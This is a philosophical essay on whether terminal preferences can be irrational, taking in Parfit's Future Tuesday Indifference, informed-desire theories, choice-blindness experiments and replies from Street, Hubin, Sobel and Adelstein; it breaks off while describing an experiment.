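This is a problem for anyone who says that decision theory puts no restrictions on what people ultimately want. A Humean could call the desire irrational because it can't be part of any consistent set of preferences. But the desire causes trouble even when it is the person's only one, so its fault would not depend on a clash with another desire. It seems better to say that the desire is intelligible and that the theory can't represent it. We can't know how much the person wants an outcome until we know whether her act maximizes expected utility,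 and we can't know that until we know how much she wants each outcome. The sentence "this sentence is false" produces a similar circle, and few people would conclude from it that there is something wrong with wanting to say false things.

The man who wants agony for its own sake can satisfy every axiom with bounded utilities, and he can do so without treating one outcome as two different ones.

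## Preferences that rest on a mistake about the world or about oneself

Philosophers discuss invented cases, such as a man who wants agony for its own sake, but in everyday life people call preferences about food, careers, housework and love irrational, usually without having thought about the axioms of rationality. In *You are not too "irrational" to know your preferences*, Daystar Eld (2024) draws on thirteen years as a therapist to argue that these critics misuse the word, because preferences are never irrational.

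### Ice cream and dishes

Ash and Bryce are walking home from dinner when Ash sees an ice cream shop and wants to go in. Bryce says that ice cream may make Ash gain weight, earn less and die sooner, and that the money would do more good spent on malaria nets. Ash doesn't dispute this but still wants the ice cream, and Bryce says that's stupid. Most people would find the remark rude. If Bryce had said "irrational" instead, Ash might have started to feel guilty about wanting the ice cream.

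Daystar Eld uses "rational" only in the epistemic and instrumental senses. A critic therefore has to show that they understand the other person's goals and that they have information the other person lacks about why the action will fail to achieve those goals, and Bryce has shown neither.

In Daystar Eld's view, rationality also has nothing to do with wanting a partner to wash the dishes sometimes, even though the partner earns five times as much and could say that their time is too valuable. This holds even if the person tries other solutions, listens to the arguments and then ends an otherwise happy relationship over the dishes. But a person who insists that a partner who won't wash dishes can't love them is making a claim that may well be false. If they turn it into an ultimatum, they may also lose something they care about more than dishes.

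One commenter objected that the post uses "want" for both terminal and instrumental preferences. Bryce may reasonably be assuming that Ash wants something tasty and also wants to be healthy, and may only be suggesting a better way to get both. Daystar Eld replied that Ash wants the ice cream itself, not just something tasty, and that caring about health doesn't commit anyone to putting it first every time. Another commenter pointed out that if we replace the ice cream with methamphetamine, Bryce looks like a hero. The reply was that the reasons against taking methamphetamine are much stronger, so taking it is much more irrational, but that this is a criticism of the choice and not of the craving.

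It helps to divide Ash's want into parts. Another commenter noticed that when people crave a restaurant chain's food, they may be remembering one unusually good meal, while the next one will probably be average. Suppose Ash is making this mistake about ice cream:

| Part of the want | What it is | What evidence can do |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal preference | to enjoy that taste | it can't show the preference to be false |
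| Belief | this shop's ice cream will taste like the best Ash has had | it can confirm or refute the belief |
| Instrumental preference | to go into this shop | it can remove the preference by refuting the belief |

A friend who has eaten at the shop could talk Ash out of going in without criticizing Ash's love of ice cream. Bryce's remarks about health instead remind Ash of another terminal preference, for a long life, which going in may frustrate. They don't refute the belief listed in the table.

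In some wants, the factual belief is harder to separate from the preference. One commenter argued that a smoker's craving includes a false prediction that smoking will be good. Another replied that the craving predicts only that the smoker will feel better for a while, which is true. The smoker may also correctly predict regretting it later. If so, the smoker hasn't made a factual mistake, and the remaining question is how much weight the present should have relative to the future.

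Experience can also change a terminal preference without correcting any belief. A person who dislikes tea-flavored ice cream at first may love it after the fifth try, but this doesn't show that the original dislike was an error. So when a philosopher says that a better-informed person would want something else, we need to ask whether the information would correct a false belief or merely change the preference.

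### Petrol and gin

Bernard Williams (1981), in *Internal and external reasons*, describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. If he mixes it with tonic and drinks it, he acts rationally relative to his belief, but as with Parfit's hotel guest, it would be odd to say that he has a reason to do it.

Williams concludes that a desire gives a person no reason to act if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong that the act would satisfy it. In the example, the man wants to drink *what is in this bottle* only because he thinks it is gin. He also wants to drink *gin*. That desire doesn't depend on the belief, but drinking from the bottle won't satisfy it. These two conditions are close to the exceptions that Hume allowed, and neither applies to a terminal preference.

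But Williams gives deliberation a larger role than Hume did. People can work out how to combine several wants, decide which of two conflicting wants matters more to them, or imagine a result more concretely. Someone who has long wanted to live alone on an island may picture a wet February day there and stop wanting it. Imagination can also create desires. Williams sets no fixed boundary between rational thought and "inspiration and conversion", and he regards this vagueness as a merit of his account.

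Whether this counts against the man's terminal preference depends on how imagining changed his mind. If he had expected long sunny days, he had a false belief. If he already knew what the weather was like and what he imagined simply put him off, it is less clear that he was mistaken before.

For Williams, deliberation must start from something the person already cares about. He considers someone who needs medicine but has no interest in staying healthy. If no false belief explains this, and deliberating from their other motives wouldn't give them such an interest, then they have no reason to take the medicine. Williams adds that we can seldom know all this, and that when we insist there is a reason, we may be thinking that the person must want to be well at some level. Once we give up that thought, we can still call people cruel, selfish or imprudent, but he thinks calling them irrational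 is "bluff".

### Wants that survive the facts

Richard Brandt was more willing to call terminal preferences irrational. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy, his term for repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant information to mind, at the times when it could make a difference, without pressure or praise from anyone else. Suppose a woman has hated dogs since one bit her as a child. If, whenever she met a dog, she thought about how few of them bite, her aversion might fade. In that case it was irrational by Brandt's test, even if she had come to dislike dogs in themselves and not because she feared being bitten.

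So Brandt does call the terminal preference irrational, but he tests it by how it responds to a treatment. If no amount of reflection could remove the aversion caused by the bite, the aversion would pass the test, although it would have the same origin and the same lack of support. The treatment can also remove wants that nothing seems wrong with. Someone who vividly pictured digestion at every meal might lose all pleasure in eating with friends, and we wouldn't conclude that the pleasure had been irrational.

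The economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true preferences. Manifest preferences are those shown in behavior, and they may result from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind. If a patient refuses an operation because she believes that one patient in ten dies of it, when the correct figure is one in a thousand, her true preference may be to have it.

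Her case doesn't require us to criticize what she ultimately wants. Harsanyi introduced the distinction to decide which preferences should count toward a society's total welfare. He also excluded malicious preferences, such as sadism and envy, from that total, but he did so on moral grounds, not because a sadist has overlooked a fact. If the man who wants agony would still want it with full information and a clear head, agony is his true preference.

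### The advice of a fully rational self

Michael Smith has tried for thirty years to show that reason can criticize terminal preferences themselves. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) restates the theory he first set out in 1994. Roughly, a person has reason to do whatever a fully rational version of her would want her to do. This ideal self serves as an adviser rather than a model to copy. A woman with perfect self-control could keep cigarettes in the house without smoking them, but she would advise her actual self, who is trying to quit, to throw them away.

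The adviser knows all the means, has no false beliefs about them, and chooses them well. Smith also adopts Williams's point about imagination, but treats it as a matter of coherence. If a person would be pleased by something whenever she vividly imagined it, she should also be inclined to bring it about when she believes she can. This gives a reason to criticize someone who is delighted by something when she vividly imagines it but has no desire for it.

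Smith adds that terminal preferences should be suitably general and should fit together into a unified whole. Suppose a man wants to protect the oaks, the beeches and the maples in his town, each for its own sake. He might do better to care about the town's trees in general, which would make sense of his separate preferences and might lead him to care about the birches too. This criticizes his terminal preferences, but only in relation to one another. The demand for unity would give no grounds for criticizing a man whose only terminal preference was for agony.

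Smith could criticize such a man's desire for agony only if all possible beings whose desires were immune to criticism would end up with the same desires, and these didn't include one for agony. His desire would then be open to criticism however well it fitted with the rest of his mind. Smith now concedes that his argument for this convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who study each other's arguments carefully. One becomes a utilitarian and the other a contractualist, who bases morality on principles that people could agree to. To say which of them has reasoned ideally, we would have to know which of their starting points deserve to be believed. We can't pick the starting points that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish that such a truth exists.

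Smith once suggested that people whose desires failed to converge would be guilty of groupthink or arrogance, but he found no way to identify these faults without first assuming which desires are correct. He still thinks we can use reason to criticize terminal preferences, and now hopes to show this by considering what it is to be a good agent.

### Sour grapes

A fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If the fox has only formed a false belief about their taste, eating one would correct it. Jon Elster was more interested in cases where people adjust their wants to what is available. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he called these wants adaptive preferences. He was criticizing the utilitarian view that a society does well if it satisfies its members' wants, because that view implies that getting people to want less could improve a society.

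A woman who has never been able to leave her village has no wish to live in a city. When she becomes able to move, she comes to prefer the city. According to Elster, we can tell whether she has learned something by asking what she would prefer if she had to go back. If she would still prefer the city, she has probably learned something from living in both places. Her preferences merely follow her circumstances if she would prefer the village again. Elster also distinguishes adaptation, which happens without the person noticing, from a deliberate effort to want only what one can have, as the Stoics recommended.

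Elster criticizes how the woman came to prefer the village. His criticism gives other people a good reason not to infer from her contentment that the village is enough for her. But it doesn't show that village life is the wrong thing to want, and someone who had freely compared it with the alternative might want it too.

A suspicious origin isn't enough to condemn a terminal preference, because ordinary attachments arise in much the same way. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, points out that if we had grown up in another town or family, we would have become attached to that one instead. Few of us would stop loving our parents on learning this. Carlsmith also describes Betty, who feels passionately about a cause only because she wants to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers. She doesn't know this, and would reject her feelings if she did. The two cases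 differ in whether the person would keep the preference after learning where it came from.

### Whether people know what they want

If Betty says she cares about the cause for its own sake, she may be making a factual mistake about herself, which evidence can correct. Daystar Eld thinks nobody is too irrational to know what they feel, although some people are too detached from their feelings to notice them. The essay *Preferences are confusing* argues nearly the opposite, that people don't know their preferences about most things and can't reliably discover them by introspection. Its first example is a simple one, whether one likes the taste of broccoli.

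The best-known evidence comes from *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). The experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In some trials he then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but in three of these he used a card trick to secretly hand them the other photograph.

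Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13 percent. They had two seconds, five seconds, or unlimited time to choose. Even those with unlimited time and quite different faces to compare noticed no more than 27 percent. When the researchers also counted people who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the total across all groups was at most 26 percent. They called the effect choice blindness.

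People who had missed a swap then explained a choice they hadn't made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some participants mentioned features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn.

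According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed but were too polite to say so. The same research group later let people taste two jams or smell two teas, then secretly switched the samples. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which extends the method to investments and pensions, reports that the effect remains when researchers allow for inattention, lack of interest and social pressure.

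These experiments give good reason to distrust people's explanations of their choices, but they are weaker evidence that people are wrong about what they terminally want. A participant with a slight preference for one face has little reason to keep track of it, and could accept the other without having misjudged anything important. The brother with the penicillin cares much more about his sister, and would notice if someone else took her place. Still, claims such as "I want this for its own sake" are usually explanations of one's choices, and Betty could give hers as sincerely as the participants who praised the wrong photograph.

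### Preferences made for the occasion

A person may sometimes have no settled preference to be right or wrong about. Kim's *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* describes an experiment in which students compared two jobs that differed only in salary and vacation. Job A paid \$31,500 with 15 days of vacation, and job B paid \$36,500 with 5 days. Most students chose B. Later the researchers asked them what salary would make a job with 5 days of vacation exactly as good as A, and most named a figure above \$36,500. A student who chose B but later says \$40,000 thinks that B pays \$3,500 too little to match A, so by that answer she prefers A.

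Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began finding such reversals in the late 1960s, and researchers have since replicated the results with many kinds of choices, including real bets. A common explanation is that people construct many preferences when asked for them, and that the form of the question affects the result. Asking people to name a salary may make them think harder about money than about time off, or the reverse.

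Kim argues that this should change what we demand of rational people. Decision theorists usually require all of a person's preferences to fit together. But to have consistent preferences about everything, she would need a view about every possible state of the world and every possible consequence, which no human can even grasp. Kim therefore begins with coherence within a single decision and treats rationality as a matter of degree.

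Salaries and vacations are mostly means to other ends, so these students' terminal preferences could have been stable even if their guesses about how much ten more days off would add to their lives were not. But if the question also affects how much they care about leisure compared with comfort, a student may have no single utility function until someone asks her. "Job A is better" is supposed to be true or false relative to that function, so without one it would be equally wrong to tell her that she is mistaken about her true preference or that she can't be.

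### Which better-informed self

Informed-desire theories need a definite answer to what a person would want under better conditions. Carlsmith, who once favored such a theory, doubts that a definite answer exists. His main objection is that different ways of improving a person lead to different wants, so choosing between those ways is already a value judgment.

He imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her. If her ideal self has read everything, it is an egoist. She now regards the book as brainwashing, but after reading it she would think it had enlightened her. A realist could say that one of these reactions is correct. An informed-desire theorist can't, because on that theory what is valuable for the altruist is determined by what she would want under ideal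 conditions.

Requiring full information doesn't remove the difficulty. A person who reads the same hundred books in a different order may end up with different values. No human brain could hold all the facts, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's favorite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. It says this light is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether his improved self has seen something precious or has just become alien to him.

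Learning more facts also doesn't settle how a person should resolve a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake. The theorist can add that the ideal self must be calm, imaginative and empathetic, but the facts give us no reason to trust what she wants when calm over what she wants when passionate. We could let the ideal self decide which procedure is ideal, but almost any procedure can produce a self who approves of it. If someone brainwashed Carlsmith into caring only about paperclips, for example, he might well regard the brainwashing as an education.

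The natural reply is that we can choose by the person's own standards. The altruist already distrusts books that make people selfish, and she trusts calm reflection and conversations with friends. Nobody has to prove that these standards are correct for everyone, because the question is only what *she* has reason to want.

Carlsmith raises three difficulties for this reply. First, people's standards conflict, so they may not determine a single procedure. Second, it is unclear why preferences about procedures should take priority over other preferences. If Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't want this, calling the second desire "higher" doesn't explain why it should take priority. Third, people can be wrong about their standards. Someone might favor a way of reflecting that protects a comforting falsehood from all further evidence, and we would like to be able to call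 this a mistake.

*Too many cooks* (Horne 2022) develops the reply further with the example of Greenie, who wants health, good company and interesting work, but most of all wants to protect the environment. If she were fully informed and perfectly coherent, she could become a marine biologist, an investor in green technology or an eco-terrorist, and these ideal selves would disagree about what she should do now. Horne considers letting them vote, but prefers to let the actual Greenie look them over and decide which to trust, because she could hardly work out the result of a vote and might not care about it if she did.

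This leaves the final decision to the ill-informed person whose judgment the theory was meant to improve. Horne answers that by then every candidate is fully informed and coherent, so Greenie can't choose one that rests on a factual error. That seems right, and the criticism of the man with the petrol still stands. But it also means that choosing the eco-terrorist wouldn't count as a mistake under the theory.

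Carlsmith accepts something close to this. In his view, a person who chooses between possible ideal selves is partly creating her values rather than discovering them. When a friend worried that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith thought the friend could reject that self.

Different procedures also agree in some cases. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any plausible version of himself would devote his life to eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so, even if his ideal selves disagree about much else. The same is probably true of most people who seem to want their own misery, since nearly any reasonable way of informing and calming them would lead them to want something else. But this depends on what those people are like. If someone still wanted agony after every such procedure, none of these theories would imply that the preference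 was a mistake.

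## Preferences said to be irrational in themselves

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) treats this as an objection to informed-desire theories. A defender of these theories could reply that nobody who knew the facts and thought clearly would want agony for its own sake. If that is true by definition, because wanting agony counts as not thinking clearly, the defender has assumed that the desire is irrational. If it is a prediction about people, it may be correct, but a complete theory of rationality should still explain what would be wrong with someone who knew the facts, thought clearly and wanted agony anyway.

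Parfit prefers what he calls the Critical Present-aim Theory. On this theory, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil her present desires, not counting those that are irrational in themselves. The theory also allows that there may be desires that reason requires everyone to have.

### A man who doesn't care about Tuesdays

Parfit's main example is a man who cares a great deal, and equally, about the quality of his experiences on every future day except Tuesdays. He never cares what he will feel on a future Tuesday, so he would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. When Tuesday arrives, he feels the pain and cares about it as anyone would.

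The man has no false beliefs. He knows how much the operation will hurt and that he is the one who will suffer. He also knows that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. People sometimes choose the worse of two pains as a penance, or to toughen themselves, but he has no such purpose. Parfit calls his attitude Future Tuesday Indifference. Parfit argues that the agony coming on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it, and that "preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

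On a Monday, the man's preferences about pain fit a simple utility function. If $p_d$ is the amount of pain he will feel on a future day $d$, then

$$U = -\sum_{d \,\neq\, \text{Tuesday}} p_d$$

Ten units of pain on Tuesday have a utility of 0 for him, and one unit on Wednesday has a utility of −1. So "it is better to have the operation on Tuesday" is true relative to his utility function, and his preferences on Monday needn't break any axiom of decision theory.

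Parfit gives two similar examples. One man cares half as much about what will happen to him more than a year from now as about what will happen sooner. He would rather have three weeks of pain in 13 months, which he counts as one and a half, than two weeks of pain in 11 months. Another man has what Parfit calls within-a-mile altruism. After a fire or flood, he gives generously to victims who live less than a mile from his home but nothing to those a mile and a quarter away. He does this because he cares much less about people beyond a mile, not because he has a rule to limit his spending. Parfit thinks it is irrational to let a mile make such a difference. He thinks it isn't irrational to care more about one's own community, and that caring about nobody else may be deplorable without being irrational.

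John Rawls gave an older example in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A man's only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. He is intelligent and earns a living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls supposes we would first look for another explanation, such as a neurosis, but concludes that if this really is the man's nature, counting grass is good for him. Piper disagrees in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, her book on Humean theories, where she discusses the grass counter alongside the person who howls at the moon. She objects that a Humean can call such ends pathological in a psychiatric sense but can't connect the pathology with irrationality.

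The grass counter is a weaker example than the man who chooses to have his operation on a Tuesday, because the grass counter enjoys counting. One can point to that pleasure as something good about his life, whereas the other man gains nothing from his agony except that it falls on a Tuesday.

### Odd, arbitrary, bad for him, irrational

These examples invite several criticisms that are easy to confuse. One is that a preference is odd, meaning that hardly anyone shares it or can understand it. Parfit doesn't object to oddity. He thinks that likes and dislikes of sensations can't be irrational, so it isn't irrational to love cold showers or to hate the sound of squeaking chalk. He also defends a whim he takes from Thomas Nagel, the wish that there should be parsley on the moon.

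Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, discusses a woman who wants a saucer of mud for no further purpose. If the mud came from her old home and reminded her of it, we would understand what it meant to her. Without such an explanation we don't, but Hubin points out that this is a fact about our understanding. It doesn't follow that she has no reason to pick up the saucer.

A preference may also be bad for the person who has it. A woman who gives up her career to nurse her brother may know that her life will go worse, but few people would call her irrational. The within-a-mile altruist's preference is said to be irrational even though it does him no harm.

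A preference is arbitrary if it treats two things differently when nothing important distinguishes them. That isn't always a fault. A shopper choosing between two identical tins of soup has no reason to take one rather than the other, but would be foolish to leave without either. Arbitrariness seems worse when it does more harm, and the man with the operation accepts agony because of an arbitrary distinction.

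Parfit uses "irrational" to mean open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree. A wholly irrational desire gives no direct reason to act, though it may give an indirect one. Someone with claustrophobia who knows that a lift is safe still has an indirect reason to get out, because being inside is so unpleasant. Future Tuesday Indifference is odd, arbitrary and bad for the man who has it, and the dispute is about whether it is also irrational.

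### The argument from agony

Parfit returned to agony in *On What Matters* (2011), where he used it to attack all theories that base reasons on desires. Applied to the man with the operation, the argument goes like this:

1. If all of a person's reasons come from his present desires, the man has no reason on Monday to avoid agony on Tuesday.
2. He does have a reason on Monday to avoid it.
3. So some reasons don't come from present desires.
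4. It is irrational to prefer something when one knows the facts that count strongly against it and nothing counts in its favour.
5. So the man's preference is irrational.

This argument doesn't require preferences to be true or false, so neither Hume's argument about truth nor Lewis's theorem refutes it. The man knows the ordinary fact of what agony is like. The realist adds only that this fact gives everyone a reason to avoid agony, whatever they want.

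Some critics deny that desire-based theories have this consequence. Others deny that the man has any reason to avoid the agony, and still others accept that he has a reason but deny that ignoring it is irrational.

### Imagining him in detail

Sharon Street, who thinks that what people have reason to do depends on what they already value, answered Parfit in the paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She argues that we call the man irrational because we haven't imagined him properly. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post in reply, explains the two ways she fills in his story.

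In one version, his preferences change at midnight. All week he arranges for his pain to fall on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets it and tries to undo the arrangement. It is almost as if another person took over his body every Tuesday and he spent the rest of the week conspiring against that person. Our objection may then be a moral one, about how he treats this other person.

This version is closest to Parfit's description and gives the moderate Humean something to criticize. On Monday the man would pay to move an operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and just after midnight he would pay far more to move it back. Like Maurice with his holidays, he would pay for changes that return him to his original plan. But this shows only that his preferences at different times conflict, not that his Monday preference is the one at fault.

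In Street's other version, the man, whom the blog post calls Indy, is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays even while he feels it. We might suppose that Indy evolved in a strange environment and that his mind goes through a weekly cycle. On Tuesdays he observes pain with the detachment of a monk walking on hot coals, so he doesn't suffer from it as we would. If so, it is sensible for him to have his operations on Tuesdays.

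The post objects that this Indy doesn't care about Tuesdays as such. If we locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell when it was Tuesday because pain would stop bothering him. He prefers to have pain when it won't make him suffer, as most of us do. To test Parfit's claim, we need a man who feels exactly the same pain every day of the week and discounts it only because he believes it is Tuesday.

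So the post describes a machine that makes Indy choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, the machine will first convince him that it is Wednesday, so that his detachment doesn't protect him. Choosing Wednesday would mean he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, while choosing Tuesday would make him no longer seem reasonable.

This is a good reply to anyone who hopes that a full description will always make the man's preference sensible. But it doesn't give Street a reason to call Indy mistaken if he coherently chooses Tuesday. It relies on readers still finding him irrational. One reader did, but said he was filling in details that the story leaves open.

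The man's preference has strange consequences. At one in the morning on a Tuesday in London, it is Monday evening in New York, so he would rather have agony in London than a pinprick in New York at the same moment. He would also have to decide which day it was on a ship crossing the date line, and whether a change to the calendar could make him dread agony on a day when he would not have minded it before. We have never met anyone who thinks like this, and it is reasonable to wonder how far our judgments about people apply to him. But we understand the choice between agony and a pinprick, and the realist thinks that is all we need to understand.

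### Arbitrary from whose point of view?

Hubin rejects Hume's argument about truth, because a gambler with reasonable beliefs can still bet irrationally. But Hubin thinks Hume's position is largely correct. In his view, a terminal preference for something possible always gives a person some reason to act on it, although he leaves open whether irrationality could make that reason weaker.

He replies to Parfit that a distinction is never simply arbitrary, only arbitrary from some point of view. Whether a pain is mine or yours may be arbitrary from the point of view of morality, but it isn't from the point of view of my own interests. Whether it falls on a Tuesday is arbitrary from both points of view, but not from the man's. To show that the man is irrational, Parfit would have to find a point of view that reason requires everyone to take, and show that the distinction is arbitrary from there.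 It wouldn't be enough to show that the distinction is arbitrary from every point of view but the man's, because reason might not require him to take any of them.

Parfit also complains that the man can't give a reason for his pattern of concern. Hubin answers that nobody can give a reason for a terminal preference. We couldn't give one either if the man asked us why we want to avoid pain on Tuesdays. If he had said that Tuesdays were special in a way that made pain less important, his indifference would have depended on that belief and wouldn't have been terminal.

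A realist will say that we can do better by answering that it will hurt. Hubin could reply that this only describes what we want to avoid, just as "it will be on a Tuesday" describes what the man doesn't mind. The two sides seem to disagree about what counts as a reason. Parfit thinks a reason for wanting something is usually a fact about the thing, and the painfulness of pain is about as clear an example as there could be. Hubin thinks such facts give people reasons only if they already care about them. Neither can persuade the other by describing agony again, since they agree about what it is like.

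Hubin also argues that even if someone found an objective standard of what is worth wanting, a preference that failed to meet it would be mistaken but might not be irrational. Jurors who convict an innocent man on excellent but misleading evidence, for example, are mistaken but not irrational.

The comparison with the jurors isn't perfect, because their ignorance excuses them, while the man knows everything relevant about his operation. If there is a standard, and the facts he knows are enough to show what it requires, he is harder to excuse. Hubin concedes that the choice between the two words may be a "verbal quibble."

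### What he will want on Tuesday

David Sobel defends desire-based theories differently, by denying that they leave the man without a reason to avoid the agony. If the operation takes place on Tuesday, the man will then have an extremely strong desire for his pain to stop, and a desire-based theory can take that desire into account on Monday.

The argument from agony is only about *present* desires. This is fair to the theories Parfit was discussing in 1984, which all concern what a person wants when acting. But someone can believe that all reasons come from desires without believing that they all come from present desires. Parfit's own account of pain makes this reply more attractive. When he imagines someone who simply wants to suffer, he describes the suffering as sensations that the person will intensely dislike and want not to be having. On this description, agony always comes with a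 desire that can supply the reason to avoid it.

If future desires count, then a young pacifist who expects to become a cynic and want the arms trade to prosper already has a reason to invest in it, which seems strange. A desire-based theory could avoid this by counting only future desires about what the person will be experiencing when she has them. It would then count the man's desire on Tuesday that the pain should stop, but not the cynic's desire that the arms trade should prosper.

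That seems to give the right answers, but the restriction needs a justification. A realist will suspect that Sobel has chosen the desires to fit the fact that suffering matters. Sobel's supporters can answer that what a person feels at a given time is her own business at that time in a way that the arms trade isn't. Even if this answer works, Sobel's view is a large change to instrumentalism. The man would have a strong reason to avoid something that he knowingly and consistently doesn't care about on Monday, so his preference would be open to criticism, though the source of the criticism would still be a desire.

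### Whether his desires are unified

Smith thinks the man is irrational because of how his desires fit together. The man wants to avoid pain on every day except Tuesday, but only an arbitrary label distinguishes pain on Tuesdays from pain on other days. In Smith's view, reason requires people to extend their terminal preferences to cases that they can't distinguish without such a label, just as it might require the man who loves oaks and beeches to care about birches.

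If this is right, a moderate Humean can call the man irrational without appealing to facts about what is worth wanting. But the Humean then needs a way to tell which distinctions are arbitrary. If we let people draw any distinction they care about, the man's desires are already unified, because he wants to avoid all pain that isn't on a Tuesday. If we say he shouldn't care about that distinction, we have made a judgment about what it is reasonable to care about. Broome raised the same difficulty about Maurice, who ranked staying at home differently depending on what he had refused.

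Oddly, the man could also meet Smith's requirement by extending his indifference to future pain from Tuesdays to the whole week. His desires would then be perfectly unified, but he would suffer far more. The within-a-mile altruist could likewise meet it by ceasing to care about his neighbours. Unity may be a virtue in a set of preferences, but a lack of unity can't be the main thing wrong with choosing agony on Tuesday.

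### Adelstein's ten cases

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, used the case to argue for moral realism in *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*. He argues that no desires are irrational if moral realism is false, and that some desires clearly are irrational. Like Parfit, he exempts tastes. He sees no error in enjoying chocolate ice cream more than vanilla, but thinks it foolish to enjoy chocolate more and aim for vanilla anyway, for no reason.

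Adelstein makes the stakes much higher than Parfit did. His character can have a pinprick on Monday or unimaginable torment every Tuesday until the sun burns out, and chooses the torment. He calls this the gravest error in human history, and complains that an anti-realist can't regard it as an error. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* applies the same argument to artificial intelligence, using Parfit's case to question whether any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

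Nine other cases follow, and they aren't equally strong. A four-year-old refuses an injection that would save him from a painful death by cancer. But children that age barely understand what such a death involves, and this one surely doesn't want to die, so an instrumentalist can say that he is choosing badly by his own standards. The people who cut or starve themselves raise the same doubts as Howard Hughes did, since we suspect that illness has affected their judgment. In the strongest cases, neither ignorance nor illness explains the preference. One person spends hours a day picking grass simply because he desires to. Unlike Rawls's grass counter, who enjoys counting, he hates it, and it gives him painful ulcers. Another person feels pain equally vividly on both sides of the body but is indifferent to pain on the left.

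Adelstein considers the reply that a choice is irrational if the person will regret it, and gives three objections:

- If all reasons depend on desires, it is unclear why regret should matter to someone who doesn't care about it in advance.
- The character will regret either choice. After choosing the pinprick, he would regret it on six days of every week.
- A character too stubborn to regret anything would still have chosen badly.

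The point about the six days is the most effective, because it shows that appealing to regret can't establish that a preference is irrational without a view about which regrets are justified. But these objections don't affect Sobel's reply, which appeals to what the character will want while he is in torment. That desire is far stronger than any regret about a pinprick.

The step from irrational desires to morality is less secure than Adelstein suggests. He says that if there are reasons that don't depend on desires, it is trivial that there are impartial ones, since we can add impartiality by imagining that we don't know who we will be. But the man's agony on Tuesday is at most evidence that he has a reason to avoid his own agony. An egoist could accept that everyone has such a reason, whatever day the agony falls on, and still ask why anyone should imagine not knowing who they will be.

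Adelstein had cited the fact that most philosophers are moral realists. A LessWrong reader replied that Adelstein himself is a utilitarian, although most philosophers reject utilitarianism, and suggested that the real problem was philosophers' reliance on intuitions. Adelstein conceded that such disagreement greatly reduces his confidence in utilitarianism, but said that the methods popular on LessWrong might be just as faulty. He also thinks there is no alternative to intuitions, because even someone who argues against trusting them has to rely on how plausible the premises seem.

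### Ten hours yesterday or one hour today

Real people have attitudes to time that somewhat resemble Future Tuesday Indifference. Many of us put off a visit to the dentist even though we know the delay will make it more painful. Parfit (1995) compares this bias towards the near with the imaginary man's attitude, and claims that the extra distance in time is no reason to postpone an ordeal, because it won't make the pain any less painful or any less ours.

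Parfit had admitted in *Reasons and Persons* that this kind of argument applies to more than timing. Changing who feels a pain, like changing when it is felt, doesn't change how bad it is. A self-interested person who criticizes impatience by appealing to the quality of the pain would have to explain why he cares more about his own pain than about a stranger's.

Another bias is even more common. In a case that Parfit calls My Past or Future Operations, you wake up in hospital and can't remember whether you have had your surgery. The surgery is safe but very painful, because the surgeon can't use an anaesthetic, and patients afterwards take a drug that makes them forget it. The nurse knows that you either had an operation yesterday and suffered for ten hours, or will have one later today and suffer for one hour. Parfit would be greatly relieved to learn that he had suffered for ten hours,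 and he expects most people to agree.

The loss of memory isn't essential. In a second version, you remember being in pain for a long time yesterday but not for how many hours. Either the pain lasted five hours and is over, or it lasted two hours and there is one more hour to come. Most of us would again hope for the five hours, even though that is more pain in total.

We can describe this bias by the weight $w$ that a person gives to an hour of past pain, where an hour of future pain has weight 1. Preferring five past hours of pain to two past hours and one future hour requires $5w < 2w + 1$, so $w < 1/3$. Preferring ten past hours to one future hour requires $10w < 1$, so $w < 1/10$.

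The obvious defence of the bias towards the future is that we can't affect the past. Parfit replies that we have the same bias when we can't affect the future either. A prisoner who is certain that his captors will torture him this afternoon doesn't think of the torture as if it were already over. One could say that the bias is a useful general habit because it directs our attention to things we can usually affect. But this would also justify the bias towards the near, because we have less time to prevent pains that are coming soon.

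### Experiments with astronauts

In *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse*, Greene, Latham and colleagues (2021) tested Parfit's guess about other people's preferences. They used the same ten-to-one ratio, but with unpleasant meals instead of surgery. They recruited 522 people in the United States through an online marketplace and kept the 302 who answered the questions and passed an attention check.

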